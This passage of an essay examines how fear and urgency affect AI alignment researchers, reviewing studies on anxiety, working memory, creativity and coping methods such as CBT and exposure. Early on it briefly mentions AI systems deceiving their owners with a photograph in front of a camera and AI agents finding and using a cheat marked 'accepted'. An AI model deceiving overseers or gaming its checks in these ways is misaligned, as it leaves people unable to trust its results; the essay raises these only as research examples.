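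Thurston, also a medal winner, had said much the same about an earlier computer proof. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computer calculation to prove that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the result, and that people still wanted to understand why it was true. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) also holds that mathematicians ultimately look to their subject for understanding. But *As Thurston Says* contrasts Thurston's essay with the views of equally distinguished colleagues who use computers and describe their work very differently.

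The medallists' answer helps alignment researchers less than it helps mathematicians. A mathematician can say that a proof nobody understands has missed the point of mathematics, but an alignment researcher is trying to prevent a disaster and would gladly accept a method that worked even if nobody could picture why.

The difficulty would be knowing that it worked. Suppose an AI produces a computer-checked proof that systems trained in a certain way never deceive their owners. The checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but somebody still has to decide whether the definition of "deceive" covers putting a photograph in front of a camera. If it covers only false statements, the proof is correct and the diamond may still be gone. People are most likely to notice this if they compare the definition with a particular case, much as Feynman told his students to look at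 the bay.

As AI systems do more of the calculating and proving, picturing the problem may become less useful for finding results and more useful for checking whether the results are about the right thing.

### Whether the picture has to frighten

Salamon's examples involve no fear. The emotion Einstein mentioned in his letter to Hadamard was the desire to arrive at logically connected ideas. Someone can also calmly picture an agent reading a file and finding a cheat marked "accepted", and can learn everything there is to learn from the scene without thinking about extinction.

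The argument about easy problems gives a stronger reason to think researchers need emotion, because a researcher who doesn't care what happens has no reason to give up comfortable work. But a researcher can care without being alarmed. A calm researcher can set aside one afternoon every few months to ask what the complete success of their project would change for the owners looking at the photograph. If the answer is "nothing", they may have to change direction and could lose a grant. Fear might push them to accept that loss, or it might push them towards whatever promises a quick result. Wentworth's account doesn't show which is more likely.

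## What fear and urgency do to thinking

The therapists Luisa Rodriguez consulted had clients who felt a constant, low-grade sense of emergency and couldn't stop checking the news. On 80,000 Hours, Spencer Greenberg told her that this state prepares a person to take drastic action against imminent danger. He said that staying in it all the time is bad for body and mind and can upset digestion.

Checking for danger helps keep the fear going. Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of it. Before each trip, the friend studies the weather reports, and he cancels if the weather looks doubtful, so each safe landing teaches him that flying is safe for people who watch the weather obsessively. A researcher who looks for AI news every hour and gets through the day may similarly come to believe that looking keeps them safe. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time,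 people who check find no new danger and only remind themselves of an old one. Rodriguez pointed out that flying really is safe and AI may not be, but reading every update doesn't make AI any safer.

### Worry and working memory

Working memory is the small, temporary store people use while they think, for example to hold the first half of a sum while they do the second. In 2007, the psychologist Michael Eysenck and his colleagues proposed attentional control theory, in which anxiety pulls attention away from a person's task and towards distractions such as a sudden noise or a worrying thought. Spalding and Nicholls (2021), in *Towards understanding the impacts of anxiety on attention*, explain that psychologists think of worry as mostly silent speech. Worry therefore competes with anything else a person is trying to remember by repeating it. Someone following a five-step argument while silently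 repeating "we have three years" may forget step two by the time she reaches step four.

Tim Moran tested the link between anxiety and working memory in a 2016 meta-analysis, which pooled 177 samples from earlier studies, about 22,000 people. In the simplest tasks, people repeated a list of digits or of positions on a grid. In some harder ones, they also had to solve a problem between items. In others, they watched a stream of items and decided whether each matched the one a few places back. Lukasik, Waris and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship of Anxiety and Stress With Working Memory Performance*, report that Moran's more anxious people did worse by about a third of a standard deviation, whichever kind of task they did. With a gap of that size, about 63% of the calmer people would beat the average anxious person, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

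Lukasik and colleagues gave ten such tasks to 503 American adults who weren't depressed, and asked them how tense, upset or calm they felt. The correlation between anxiety and performance was −0.13 for tasks with positions on a grid, −0.08 for tasks with digits and −0.06 for matching items in a stream. Only the first was statistically significant, and the team concluded that working memory is fairly robust against everyday anxiety. Moran's result is also small, roughly equivalent to a correlation of −0.16. In both studies, anxiety accounts for less than 3% of the differences in performance between people.

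It may not even cause those differences, because people who struggle to concentrate may become anxious as a result. Experiments that make people stressed on purpose are better evidence. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, summarises a meta-analysis of such experiments by Grant Shields and his colleagues, who found that stress impaired both working memory and the ability to switch flexibly between tasks. (Dang disputes how they sorted some of the tasks, and Shields (2017), in *Response*, defends the sorting, but they disagree mainly about a different skill, that of holding back a response or ignoring a distraction.)

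The harm seems to depend on the task and the source of the fear. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition* reviews experiments in which people wait for a possible electric shock. It reports that they can still repeat a list of digits, but do worse when they must keep updating what they remember and ignore what they no longer need. Frightening pictures, or holding a hand in ice water, have reduced even how much people can hold in mind.

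Demanding work can also reduce anxiety. Vytal, Arkin and colleagues (2016) note in *Induced-anxiety differentially disrupts working memory in generalized anxiety disorder* that when healthy people under threat of shock do a more demanding task, their anxiety falls and their working memory holds up. This may partly explain why some people in Greenberg's survey felt less anxious once they had started working on the problem. Anxiety might then impair a researcher's thinking little while she is absorbed in a proof and a good deal while she is deciding what to prove next.

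### Why the inverted U is a poor guide

A worried researcher may well have heard that a moderate amount of stress is best for performance. Textbooks call this the Yerkes–Dodson law and draw it as an upside-down U, where performance rises with arousal up to a point, then falls.

In a 1908 experiment by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, mice had to tell white from black to avoid an electric shock, and they learned faster as the shock got stronger. When they had to tell black from grey, which is harder, they learned faster with a medium shock than with the strongest one. In the 1950s, the psychologist Donald Hebb drew a single inverted-U curve for all tasks without mentioning Yerkes and Dodson, and later researchers attached their names to it. Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, who recount this history in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (2007), suspect that the 1908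 paper may be the most cited and least read in science.

The single curve is wrong about memory. More than thirty years after Lincoln's assassination, most adults could still describe in detail the day they heard the news, so strong emotion doesn't always impair the mind. The curve is also very hard to test, because nobody can say beforehand where its peak lies. Whether a frightened researcher does well or badly, the result can be made to fit by placing her near the peak or past it. Yet *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making*, published in 2026, still treats the inverted U as a central regularity, while granting that its exact shape is disputed.

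Diamond and colleagues prefer the original finding, that strong arousal helps with easy tasks and hurts with hard ones. Alignment research is hard, so this would count against fear, but the finding comes from mice choosing between black and grey and may not apply to a person deciding how to test whether an AI system is lying. People also disagree about which tasks are hard. J. A. Easterbrook argued more precisely in 1959 that strong emotion reduces the number of cues a person can use at once. This helps when only one cue matters, because the person ignores the rest, but hurts when the answer depends on several. For example, a witness to a robbery who stares at the gun can describe it well afterwards but may not recognise the man who held it.

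If Easterbrook is right, an alarmed researcher studying the cheating AI agents would be more likely to watch the teammate and miss the sentence in the instructions. Vision scientists mostly think the opposite, that arousal broadens attention, according to *Pre-stimulus pupil-linked arousal enhances initial stimulus availability and accelerates decay* (2026). But by arousal they tend to mean the slight alertness that widens a pupil, which is not much like dread.

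### Stress, mood and new ideas

In a typical test of creativity, people get a few minutes to list as many uses as they can for a brick, and judges rate how original the answers are. *A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) pooled 102 results. People in a good mood were somewhat more creative than people in a neutral one (a correlation of 0.15). Bad moods as a group made no significant difference (−0.03), but fear and anxiety were associated with lower creativity, while sadness had no clear effect.

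The same three psychologists also argued that year, in *Hedonic tone and activation level in the mood-creativity link*, that moods which rouse people, including fear, produce more ideas than moods which slow them down. Both claims can be true, because a frightened person may keep listing uses for a brick longer than a gloomy or very relaxed one and still do worse than someone in no particular mood.

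Stress has a more complicated effect. *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity* (Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian, 2010) combined 76 experiments and found that people who expected mild judgement of their work were more creative than unstressed people, while those who expected severe judgement were less creative. People were also less creative the less control they had over the situation. A newer meta-analysis, *The double-edged sword of stress*, puts the overall effect of stress at −0.20 standard deviations, so about 58% of unstressed people do better than the average stressed person. It also found a version of the inverted U, with a small gain in creativity from mild judgement and a clear loss from severe judgement, but the gain could have been chance.

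The laboratory finding about control seems the most relevant to AI. Two researchers might give the same odds of catastrophe, but one thinks her experiments could change those odds and the other thinks nothing will. If the finding carries over to their work, the second researcher will probably have fewer good ideas.

Studies of ordinary jobs have found something similar. LePine, Podsakoff and LePine (2005) pooled research on stress at work and separated challenges, such as a heavy workload or a deadline, from hindrances, such as red tape or unclear instructions. Hindrances lowered performance. Challenges also wore people down, but on balance they raised performance, partly because they were motivating. Alignment researchers often face both kinds of stress, since they have deadlines, which may help them, and nobody can tell them what would count as finishing the job.

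### Minutes in a laboratory and years in a job

The laboratory tasks are very short, while alignment research takes years. In Lukasik's test, people had just under two seconds to respond to each item in the stream, and they finished all ten tasks and the questionnaires in about an hour and a half. None of the experiments and meta-analyses described here tested alignment researchers in particular. Greenberg's survey comes closest, but it asked people to judge the harm to their own productivity, and they can't easily know how productive they would otherwise have been.

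Over years, the effect could be much larger than a third of a standard deviation if fear makes people lose sleep or leave the field, or smaller if they get used to the fear. Lukasik and colleagues also asked people how stressful the previous month had been, which at least covers a longer period, and the correlations with working memory were again weak (between −0.05 and −0.14). But they had excluded everyone with more than mild symptoms of depression, and so probably some of the people whom stress had affected most.

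The small effects on working memory may matter less than any effect on which problem a researcher chooses. A year spent on the wrong problem may produce nothing useful, whereas thinking 5% less clearly would make the year's work only slightly worse.

### How urgency changes the choice of problems

John Wentworth's account of the field leaves unclear whether fear would make researchers brave enough to take on hard problems or push them towards quick results. Experiments on decision-making suggest it would push them towards quick results. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes a meta-analysis in which stress made people's choices worse in situations where seeking rewards and taking risks is a disadvantage. This may be because stressed people go for large, immediate rewards and neglect possible losses, or because they choose before looking at all the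 options. Either habit would favour projects that promise results soon.

In *Please don't throw your mind away*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023) describes a conversation he often has with people who have just become worried about AI. The newcomer plans to learn machine learning because others say it matters. When Benson-Tilsen asks what they have been curious about lately, they show him a video of an octopus swirling strangely. Their theory is that the octopus is trying to look like a large, coordinated army, as early humans may have done by dancing in unison. They love animal behaviour but haven't thought about it recently because they have been trying to start on machine learning.

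He objects to people suppressing their curiosity about things that aren't urgent, not to studying machine learning or working hard and fast. Urgency can lead to real thinking, in which someone works backwards from a goal to what they would need to understand. It can also lead to fake thinking, in which they rehearse arguments from a blog post and never notice a contradiction. Either way, he thinks, urgency tends to crowd out play, by which he means following an idea because it is interesting.

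One reader found that whenever a new idea came up, he instantly asked whether it would help him reach his goal. Most ideas failed that test, and he trimmed the rest to fit the goal until they felt like obligations. Another reader pointed out that even very useful ideas look unpromising at first, so a person who asks after a few seconds whether an idea will have an impact will nearly always answer "probably not" and drop it.

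Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose there are 100 ideas that alignment researchers could explore, and 5 of them would turn out to be valuable. At first glance, only 6 look useful, and 1 of those is among the valuable 5. Each researcher has time to explore 6 ideas. One who picks the 6 that look useful will find 1 valuable idea, while one who picks 6 at random will on average find 0.3:

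6 × 5/100 = 0.3

So it pays a lone researcher in a hurry to be strict. But if 50 researchers are all strict in the same way, they all explore the same 6 ideas and find the same 1 valuable idea between them. If each of them instead picks 6 at random, the chance that all 50 miss any particular idea is:

0.94^50 ≈ 0.045

Together they can expect to find about 4.8 of the 5. This result is a reason for some researchers to follow their interests even when time is short, although people's curiosity isn't random and a well-organised field could assign different ideas to different people. Benson-Tilsen similarly says that a sense of fun leads people to think about things that others aren't.

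Deference has the same effect as a shared filter. Newcomers who feel they have no time to form a view will ask whoever seems to know, and if they all ask the same few people, they will end up on the same few projects. Urgency can also be comfortable. A reviewer of Salamon's essay *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* noticed that he was drawn to emergencies because they leave him no choice about what to do. In a fire, he doesn't have to weigh options or take responsibility for the rest of his life.

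Salamon writes there that she has seen effective altruists burn themselves out on "random ML internships" because of AI risk, a trade she thinks makes no sense. Many people have told her that they lost serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of effective altruism or AI safety. She guesses that this usually made them less useful to AI safety in the long run, since exhausted people are worse at noticing anything new. She would rather they try research that might surprise them than research that feels predictable.

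The evidence for all this is mostly testimony. One alignment researcher commented under Benson-Tilsen's essay that they spent their first six months in the field following whatever was fun, and that this produced most of what makes them useful. They then worked mostly out of duty for two years and were less productive. But the first six months in a new field may be the easiest time to find something new, whatever the researcher's mood. Another reader thought it too convenient that Benson-Tilsen's examples of play were nearly all mathematics and physics, when most people play sports or dance. Benson-Tilsen was also fairly sceptical that AI as capable as people would arrive very soon, and his advice has a bigger downside if it does. He agrees that some people are suited to intense, urgent work, and hopes that those who aren't will stop feeling pressure to copy them.

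### Whether fear fits and whether it helps

Someone could accept all these findings and still think researchers ought to be afraid. Rodriguez told Greenberg that the problems she works on are exceptionally big and probably deserve more worry than they get, and she asked how much anxiety would be right. He asked what hypervigilance is for, and compared researchers to Olympic athletes, who rest because they want to win.

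Rodriguez asked whether the fear is fitting, and Greenberg answered a different question, whether it is useful. Fear is fitting when what a person fears is dangerous, and useful when it leads to a better outcome. A climber on a narrow ledge has good reason to fear the drop, but the fear makes her legs shake. A student who is sure to pass has no good reason to fear the exam, but the fear may get him to revise. Evidence that alarm uses up working memory therefore doesn't show that AI is safe, nor does a strong argument that AI is dangerous show that people think better when frightened.

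Even when fear is fitting, that doesn't settle how often to feel it, either. A family living beside an active volcano doesn't seem to need to be afraid every minute, but they would seem to be making a mistake if they could never be afraid of it. The same goes for a researcher who feels nothing about extinction, though she might be missing something about its importance and still be just as good at designing experiments.

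Fear can also help people think. The philosopher Charlie Kurth argues in *The Anxious Mind* (2018) that one kind of anxiety comes from being unsure what to do, and that it makes people stop, gather information and deliberate. A researcher benefits from unease about her project if it leads her to spend a week finding out whether it could work. In the fire, by contrast, the reviewer of Salamon's essay felt that he had nothing to decide. People are likely to choose better problems when anxiety makes them question what to work on, and worse ones when alarm makes them feel they already know.

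Salamon thinks alarm can also work as a wake-up call. Having cancer left a friend of hers more in touch with what mattered, and she suspects that some people turn to AI risk hoping for the same thing. They might find the courage to face a conflict, or drop a safe project for one that could teach them something. She suggests looking at how people live to tell whether they have woken up or are burning out. People who have woken up keep their homes in good order, exercise and take an interest in new things, while people who are burning out live on stimulants and say they have no time for textbooks.

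Frightening people can also get them to act. A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues pooled more than a hundred papers on messages meant to frighten people into acting, such as health warnings. The messages changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.29 standard deviations on average. They worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, which is difficult to do for AI. They also worked better when they asked for a single act, such as getting a vaccination, than when they asked for something people had to keep doing. Research is ongoing work, unlike resigning from a company or abandoning a hopeless project.

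## Ways of taking the risk seriously without constant alarm

Fear may push someone to resign from a company, but a researcher has to work on the problem for years, so she needs a sustainable way to take the danger seriously. Hutchinson (2026), in *Feelings about the end of the world*, points out that society has no established norms for how to feel about a real chance of extinction within a decade or two. People have to work it out for themselves, and they reach very different answers.

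*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) separates the questions of what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel. An alarmed person tends to answer them all at once, reasoning that because AI might kill everyone, she must work tonight, read every new post and be afraid. Most advice aims to change one of the last three answers, not her belief.

### Keeping some distance

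Salamon grants that some researchers do well by reasoning about the risk without letting it affect them deeply. One way to do this is to treat extinction as one danger among many. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects advice of this kind from across the field, including an essay by a writer called Justis. Justis argues that if the chance of an AI apocalypse is 2%, parents can worry about it as they worry about seat belts. Americans have about a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash and a 14% chance of dying of cancer, but they still have children and make plans.

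This is a sensible way to think about one's own death, but cancer mostly kills people who have already lived a long time, and it doesn't also kill everyone they know. So a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is much worse than a 14% chance of cancer. Scammell and DivineMango suggest that the argument no longer holds if the near-term risk is above about 40%.

C. S. Lewis gave similar advice about the atomic bomb. He wrote that people had always lived with plagues, raiders and railway accidents, so if the bomb came they should be doing "sensible and human things" such as teaching, playing tennis or bathing the children. Lewis was writing for people who could do nothing about the bomb. His advice suits the bus driver better than her sister in alignment research, who also has to decide how much of her day to give to the problem.

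For people who can't keep their distance, Salamon recommends talking to someone who has been through the same thing. CFAR also explained to newcomers why hobbies and honesty still matter when the stakes are high, and taught them about the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten researchers each think of the same drastic step, such as publishing a dangerous security flaw to force companies to slow down. The step would do more harm than good, and each researcher has a 90% chance of realising this. If any one of them can take the step alone, the chance that somebody does is:

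1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

A person who feels that everything depends on them, and who has thought of something drastic that nobody else has done, should ask whether the others had a good reason for not doing it.

Salamon's evidence that these conversations and ideas help is that participants sometimes said so, and she calls the help partial. Someone who offers this kind of conversation commented on her essay that meditation teachers rarely warn students about long periods of confusion, because a monastery's strict routine gets monks through them. A researcher who works alone from home has no such routine, so it may help to keep regular meals, working hours and a weekly football match even when they seem pointless.

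Friends who think the danger is nonsense can help too. Spencer Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that arguing about the facts usually makes both people feel more distant. He suggested saying something like "I have to think about this all day, and I find it disturbing", since a friend can sympathise with that without agreeing about AI. Luisa Rodriguez doubted that all her relatives could respond that way.

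### Separating mood from forecast

In her summary of that interview, Rodriguez (2026) writes that feeling calm can seem to prove that a person hasn't taken the situation in. Nate Soares of MIRI rejects this idea in his series *Replacing Guilt*. He thinks many people try to keep an internal "grim-o-meter" matched to the state of the world, like a film detective who grows grimmer as a kidnapped child's danger increases and relaxes only when the child is safe.

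The detective's mood can track the danger to one child, but a person has perhaps a dozen levels of grimness, too few to reflect a danger to billions of people. Anyone who matched their mood to that danger would stay at the grimmest level until humanity was safe, which might take the rest of their life. Soares recommends that people set their mood by what is in front of them. They can be grim while pushing through hard work and cheerful at a picnic that afternoon, without changing their minds about the risk.

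Soares argues well that a rational person needn't be miserable, but someone can accept the argument and stay miserable, just as people can accept that flying is safe and still be afraid of it. One reader replied that he couldn't detach his grim-o-meter on command. Another suggested looking for a hidden belief that feeling bad about a problem helps to solve it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote in his partly joking April 2022 post "Death with Dignity" that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment. Someone whose only goal is survival may then give up, or may start believing in an unlikely rescue because they can't work without hope. Yudkowsky proposed that people instead aim to improve the odds of survival, however poor, and called each improvement "dignity".

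He measured dignity in log-odds, a scale on which every doubling of the odds counts equally. Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 1,000, or about 0.1%. A project that doubles them adds only a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly seems worth getting out of bed for. But if ten projects each double the odds, the result is:

2^10 = 1,024, so the odds become 1,024 to 1,000, or about 51%

On this scale, each of the ten projects accounts for a tenth of the progress. But a project gets the same credit even if the other nine never happen and the chance of survival is still only 0.2%. The scale can keep people motivated, but it is a poor measure of how much good they have done.

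*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a summary of the post, stresses that people pursuing the new goal shouldn't take rash and extreme actions for the good of humanity, because nobody can work out all the consequences and an action that looks bad to most people probably is bad.

The framing upset some of the people it was meant to help. One reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, found it demotivating and depressing, though he was willing to assume Yudkowsky was right about the odds. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from card games, where an out is a card that could still win a losing game. A player with two outs left plays every turn as though one of them is coming, because that is the only way to win. In *Dying with Whimsy*, another writer objects to speaking of doom as nearly certain, and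 thinks people do best if they can work well whatever the odds.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025) because readers kept asking how he copes. He is a novelist as well as a researcher, and he regards going mad as the world ends as a cliché he can refuse. He also describes deciding to stay sane. He doubts that either method will work for others, and he is probably right, because people who can stay calm by deciding to were not in much distress to begin with. A reader objected that madness may not be as dramatic as it is in films. Someone who has lived to leave a mark on the world may sincerely not know what a sane response would be once they expect the world to end. They need new reasons for what they do, which refusing a cliché doesn't give them.

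### Accepting the danger

Greenberg borrows an exercise from the psychiatrist David Burns, who helped popularise cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). A person imagines a magic dial that controls how much of an emotion they feel, and says where they would set it. Burns noticed that patients often resisted therapy because they thought the therapist wanted to turn their fear down to zero, which seemed wrong to them. Rodriguez had just said that her fear still felt like the correct response to the facts, but when Greenberg asked where she would set the dial, she immediately said she would turn it way down, though not to zero.

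Asking the question doesn't by itself reduce fear, but someone who no longer thinks they ought to be terrified may stop resisting things that would calm them.

Greenberg mainly suggests acceptance, by which he means no longer mentally rebelling against a fact while still working to change it. He compares two patients who will probably die within a year but might survive if they do everything right. One insists that it will all work out and may skip treatment. The other accepts that they may die and takes every treatment that could help. Ladish also thought of a terminally ill patient when he read Yudkowsky's post, but he pictured someone peaceful who had stopped fighting. Because the same image can encourage one person and discourage another, someone who finds acceptance depressing may need a different one, such as Greenberg's warrior who goes into battle knowing that his whole people could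 die.

Greenberg also compares two people with $7,000 in the bank. One had $10,000 and lost $3,000 to a scam, while the other had $4,000 and received a windfall. The first feels terrible until they get used to having $7,000. Greenberg thinks people suffer for longer when they resist getting used to a loss. The comparison needs care when applied to a loss that hasn't happened. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% should get used to living with that risk, not to the idea that everyone will die, which she doesn't believe.

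When Rodriguez worries that the situation may be hopeless, she thinks about where her work could matter. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that things will go well whatever she does, a 50% chance that they will go badly whatever she does, and a 20% chance that work like hers will decide the outcome. When she chooses between two projects, she only needs to consider the 20%, since her choice makes no difference otherwise. Rodriguez lets herself feel sad about the cases where nothing would have helped, and then gets on with her work.

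This reasoning suits choices about work, but it can mislead people about the rest of their lives. The researcher should remember the 50% when she decides whether to put off seeing her parents until she retires. The reasoning can also turn into wishful thinking if she keeps adding assumptions. If her plan matters only when three independent, unlikely events all happen, each with a 10% chance, it matters in one future in a thousand.

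### Why the usual therapist's question can fail

A CBT therapist often asks an anxious client to list the evidence for and against a thought, such as "she doesn't like me any more" when a friend hasn't replied to a message. This usually makes the thought less convincing, and the client feels better.

Greenberg thinks re-examining the evidence for a fear is unhelpful for someone who works on extinction risk. She has already weighed the evidence, perhaps for years, and concluded that the danger is real. If she weighs it again, she will probably reach the same conclusion and feel just as bad, and she may also decide that her therapist doesn't take her seriously.

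But the same question could work on other thoughts. The evidence may support "AI might cause extinction" but not "I have to read every post about it." Greenberg himself uses a version of the question on people who say humanity is certainly doomed, and tells them they are overconfident. A therapist could therefore ask a client what she thinks will happen if she takes Saturday off, without challenging her estimate of the risk.

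### Exposure instead of checking

Greenberg used to be so afraid of talking to strangers that he could barely function at parties. When he was in his early twenties, a therapist sent him to bars, at first only to ask people the time. Later he had to comment on their drinks, and eventually he asked men he didn't know for a hug. He expected them to punch him, but nobody reacted badly. This is exposure therapy, in which a person predicts a disaster, stays in the situation, and finds out that it doesn't happen.

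Reading frightening news all day can resemble exposure therapy, except that the reader never tests a prediction. Similarly, Greenberg's friend checks the weather before every flight, so he never finds out what happens when he doesn't. A researcher can't test whether AI is safe by getting through a day without a catastrophe, but she can test smaller predictions, such as that she will miss something vital if she doesn't look at the news until the evening, or that she couldn't stand not knowing.

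She should probably begin with an hour. Greenberg recommends building up gradually. Starting with the most frightening thing can also work and may be faster, but people who do this often run away or use a coping ritual to get through it, and so learn the wrong lesson. Rodriguez says she always makes the mistake of starting too big.

People can stop checking the news more easily if important stories will reach them anyway. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day, and suggests that people who work on AI choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. He compares this to a good to-do list, which people trust enough to stop going over their tasks in their heads. Some jobs require fast news, such as protecting a company's servers from newly discovered flaws. A team of ten could take turns, so that each person watches the news every tenth working day and otherwise hears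 about anything urgent from a colleague.

People also scroll because they are tired and want a break. Greenberg advises replacing the scrolling with something restful, such as a walk or a call to a friend. Replacing it with useful work fails because the person still needs the rest.

In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), the therapists Jenny and Justin Matthews likewise tell clients to limit what they read about AI, and to look things up out of interest rather than fear. For clients whose chests tighten or who struggle to breathe, they suggest naming five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. They also tell people to put their energy into what they can control until there is "more concrete, undeniable information". This is reasonable advice for a worried student, but an alignment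 researcher can't follow the last part, because her job is to act before the evidence is undeniable.

### Getting going again

Some people don't check the news because they have given up. Greenberg compares depression to being trapped in a cave with enough food and water but nothing worth doing. A depressed person may think they must decide whether anything matters before they can get up, but he says the evidence points to something much simpler.

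In behavioural activation, depressed people list activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy one, do it, and then rate how much they enjoyed it. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted, which makes it easier to go out the next time. Without the exercise, someone who feels low skips seeing friends, spends the day lying at home, feels worse and skips seeing them again.

Working on the problem can have the same effect. One activist who was terrified of speaking to strangers about AI began by handing out flyers, which seemed hard to get wrong. The activist expected mockery, but nearly everyone was kind, and the activist had fun. Someone who already works seventy hours a week, though, probably needs something other than more work on AI.

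### What the trials tested

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on patients whose fears were not about AI. In 2018, Joseph Carpenter and colleagues pooled 41 trials that compared CBT for anxiety and related disorders with a placebo, such as a dummy pill. Across 2,843 patients, CBT reduced symptoms by 0.56 standard deviations more than the placebo, so about 71% of CBT patients did better than the average placebo patient.

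Behavioural activation has worked about as well as a more expensive treatment. In a 2016 trial by David Richards and colleagues, 440 English adults with depression received either behavioural activation from junior mental health workers or CBT from trained psychotherapists. A year later, both groups averaged 8.4 on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27.

These results may not carry over to people who fear extinction. A patient with a phobia of lifts gets better partly by learning that lifts are safe, but a researcher needs to become less afraid without becoming less accurate about AI. Cancer survivors who fear that the disease will return are a closer comparison, because it might. In 2017, Phyllis Butow and colleagues reported a trial with 222 such survivors. Some learned to relax, while others had therapy that included acceptance, a sensible schedule for checking their bodies, and setting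 goals based on their values. The second group's fear fell further, without therapists needing to persuade them that they were safe. Some of the difference remained six months later.

But cancer survivors don't usually believe that they could cure cancer by working harder, so the trial provides little evidence about guilt. Greenberg's survey asked people who work on catastrophic risks what had helped them. The remedies most often picked by people who had tried them were therapy, medication, and talking to friends and family. But people choose their own remedies, and those who recover may credit whatever they were doing at the time.

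Rethink Wellbeing, which runs peer-led groups based on CBT for people in effective altruism, has said that its programme might add 4 to 8 productive hours to a person's week. That would be a large gain for a free course, equal to 10% to 20% of a 40-hour week. But the organisation gave this estimate in a comment that also invited people to join, and its earlier groups were for ambitious altruists in general. People also tend to sign up when they are doing unusually badly, and many would improve without help. To find out how much the course adds, the organisation could randomly offer places to half its applicants and compare the two groups a few months later.

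### Finding a better motive than guilt

Greenberg takes seriously people's fear that without guilt they would stop working. He repeats a distinction that Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, made between "dirty fuel" (harsh self-criticism) and "clean fuel" (motives that don't hurt). He accepts that dirty fuel works for many successful people, at least for a while.

He doesn't think anyone can swap one for the other overnight, so he suggests experimenting with things that matter less. Rodriguez said she might study a subject because she feared people would judge her for not knowing it. He told her to ask whether she had any other reason to learn it. If she found it interesting, she could study the parts that interested her, even if that covered the subject less efficiently. If she had no other reason, that would also be worth knowing.

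Soares aims to remove guilt as a motive entirely. Some people tell him they would do terrible things without it, and he compares them to people who say the same about losing their belief in God. Others say guilt stops them from repeating their mistakes. He answers that if they keep making the same mistake, they aren't learning from the guilt and should try something else.

Interest also leaves less room for self-deception than guilt does. Two people who commented on Salamon's essay thought that doing things because they are important invites self-deception. It is hard to judge whether a project is important, and a person may want to misjudge it, whereas people usually know whether something interests them. But an interesting project can be useless, so researchers still have to ask occasionally whether their work matters.

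The difficulty of alignment frightens most people when they first think seriously about it, but it attracts some. Scammell and DivineMango quote one of them, John Wentworth, who says that part of him looks at a rickety ladder leading thirty feet down into a dark tunnel and wants to climb down.

Duncan Sabien suggests that people should judge themselves by whether they did their best with what they had, so that even extinction couldn't make them failures. This may comfort someone who fears a bad outcome, but it could make things worse for someone who lies awake asking whether they did their best, since they can always think of an hour they could have used better.

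Rodriguez dealt with that feeling by talking to it, using an approach similar to the Internal Family Systems therapy that helped Kaj Sotala. She imagined the part of her that wanted to work 80 hours a week because it thought this was the most moral choice. She thanked it for wanting her to be good, told it that she had decided to have a child anyway, and grieved for the career it had wanted. She thinks it would otherwise have kept telling her she was a bad person. Greenberg uses the technique too, but warns against believing that we literally contain several little people.

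### Leaving the subject alone

Some people would do best to think about AI risk much less. In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, the writer intends to carry on as normal, because normal life is "more than enough". But they also say that thinking about short timelines has shaken them out of some low moods and helped them appreciate the world.

One person who found the subject maddening suggested that people with no plans to work on AI phone their elected representatives every month or two, delete Twitter and otherwise not think about it too much. People who did this would still be doing most of what an ordinary citizen can do, and reading the news for two hours a day wouldn't add anything.

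More is lost when the person could have done useful research. If many capable people avoid the subject because it frightens them, the field will consist of those who were never frightened and those who stayed despite the harm. But people who leave can return. Rose Hadshar twice stopped caring about such problems and later came back. Her love of novels and poetry was one reason she hadn't wanted to be around people in effective altruism and AI safety. She is very glad she didn't give up reading to fit in, because a novel got her out of her first bad period.

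### Choosing an approach

Scammell and DivineMango warn that an approach that helps one person may harm another. Nobody has tested which approaches work for whom. But each is meant to address a particular problem, so a person can start by working out which problem they have.

| The problem | A sign of it | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Checking keeps the fear going | Reading the news brings relief, which soon wears off | A few trusted sources at fixed times, and practice at not looking |
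| The person thinks their mood must match the stakes | Enjoying an afternoon feels like a betrayal | The magic dial, or Soares's advice about the grim-o-meter |
| The person thinks too much depends on them | They would feel relieved to hear that somebody else could do their job | Small experiments with motives other than guilt |
| An older feeling of worthlessness has attached itself to AI | They feel the same guilt about a sick friend or a failed exam | Therapy aimed at that feeling |
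| Their values have lost their old reasons | They have a free day and can't see why a hobby or a promise matters | Talking to someone who has been through it |
| They have lost hope | They have stopped doing things they used to enjoy | Behavioural activation |

A researcher may have several of these problems at once. Suppose she checks the news forty times a day and also feels guilty whenever she rests. If she only cuts out the news, she may fill that time with work and wear herself out faster.

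She may also misjudge her own state, like the person Salamon knew who wrongly thought the subject was safe for them. Several people in Greenberg's survey advised newcomers to act before they burn out. The first signs can include sleeping badly, waking up tense every day or losing some motivation, and a partner or housemate may notice them first. Someone who can no longer sleep or work should see a doctor or therapist before trying any of this alone.
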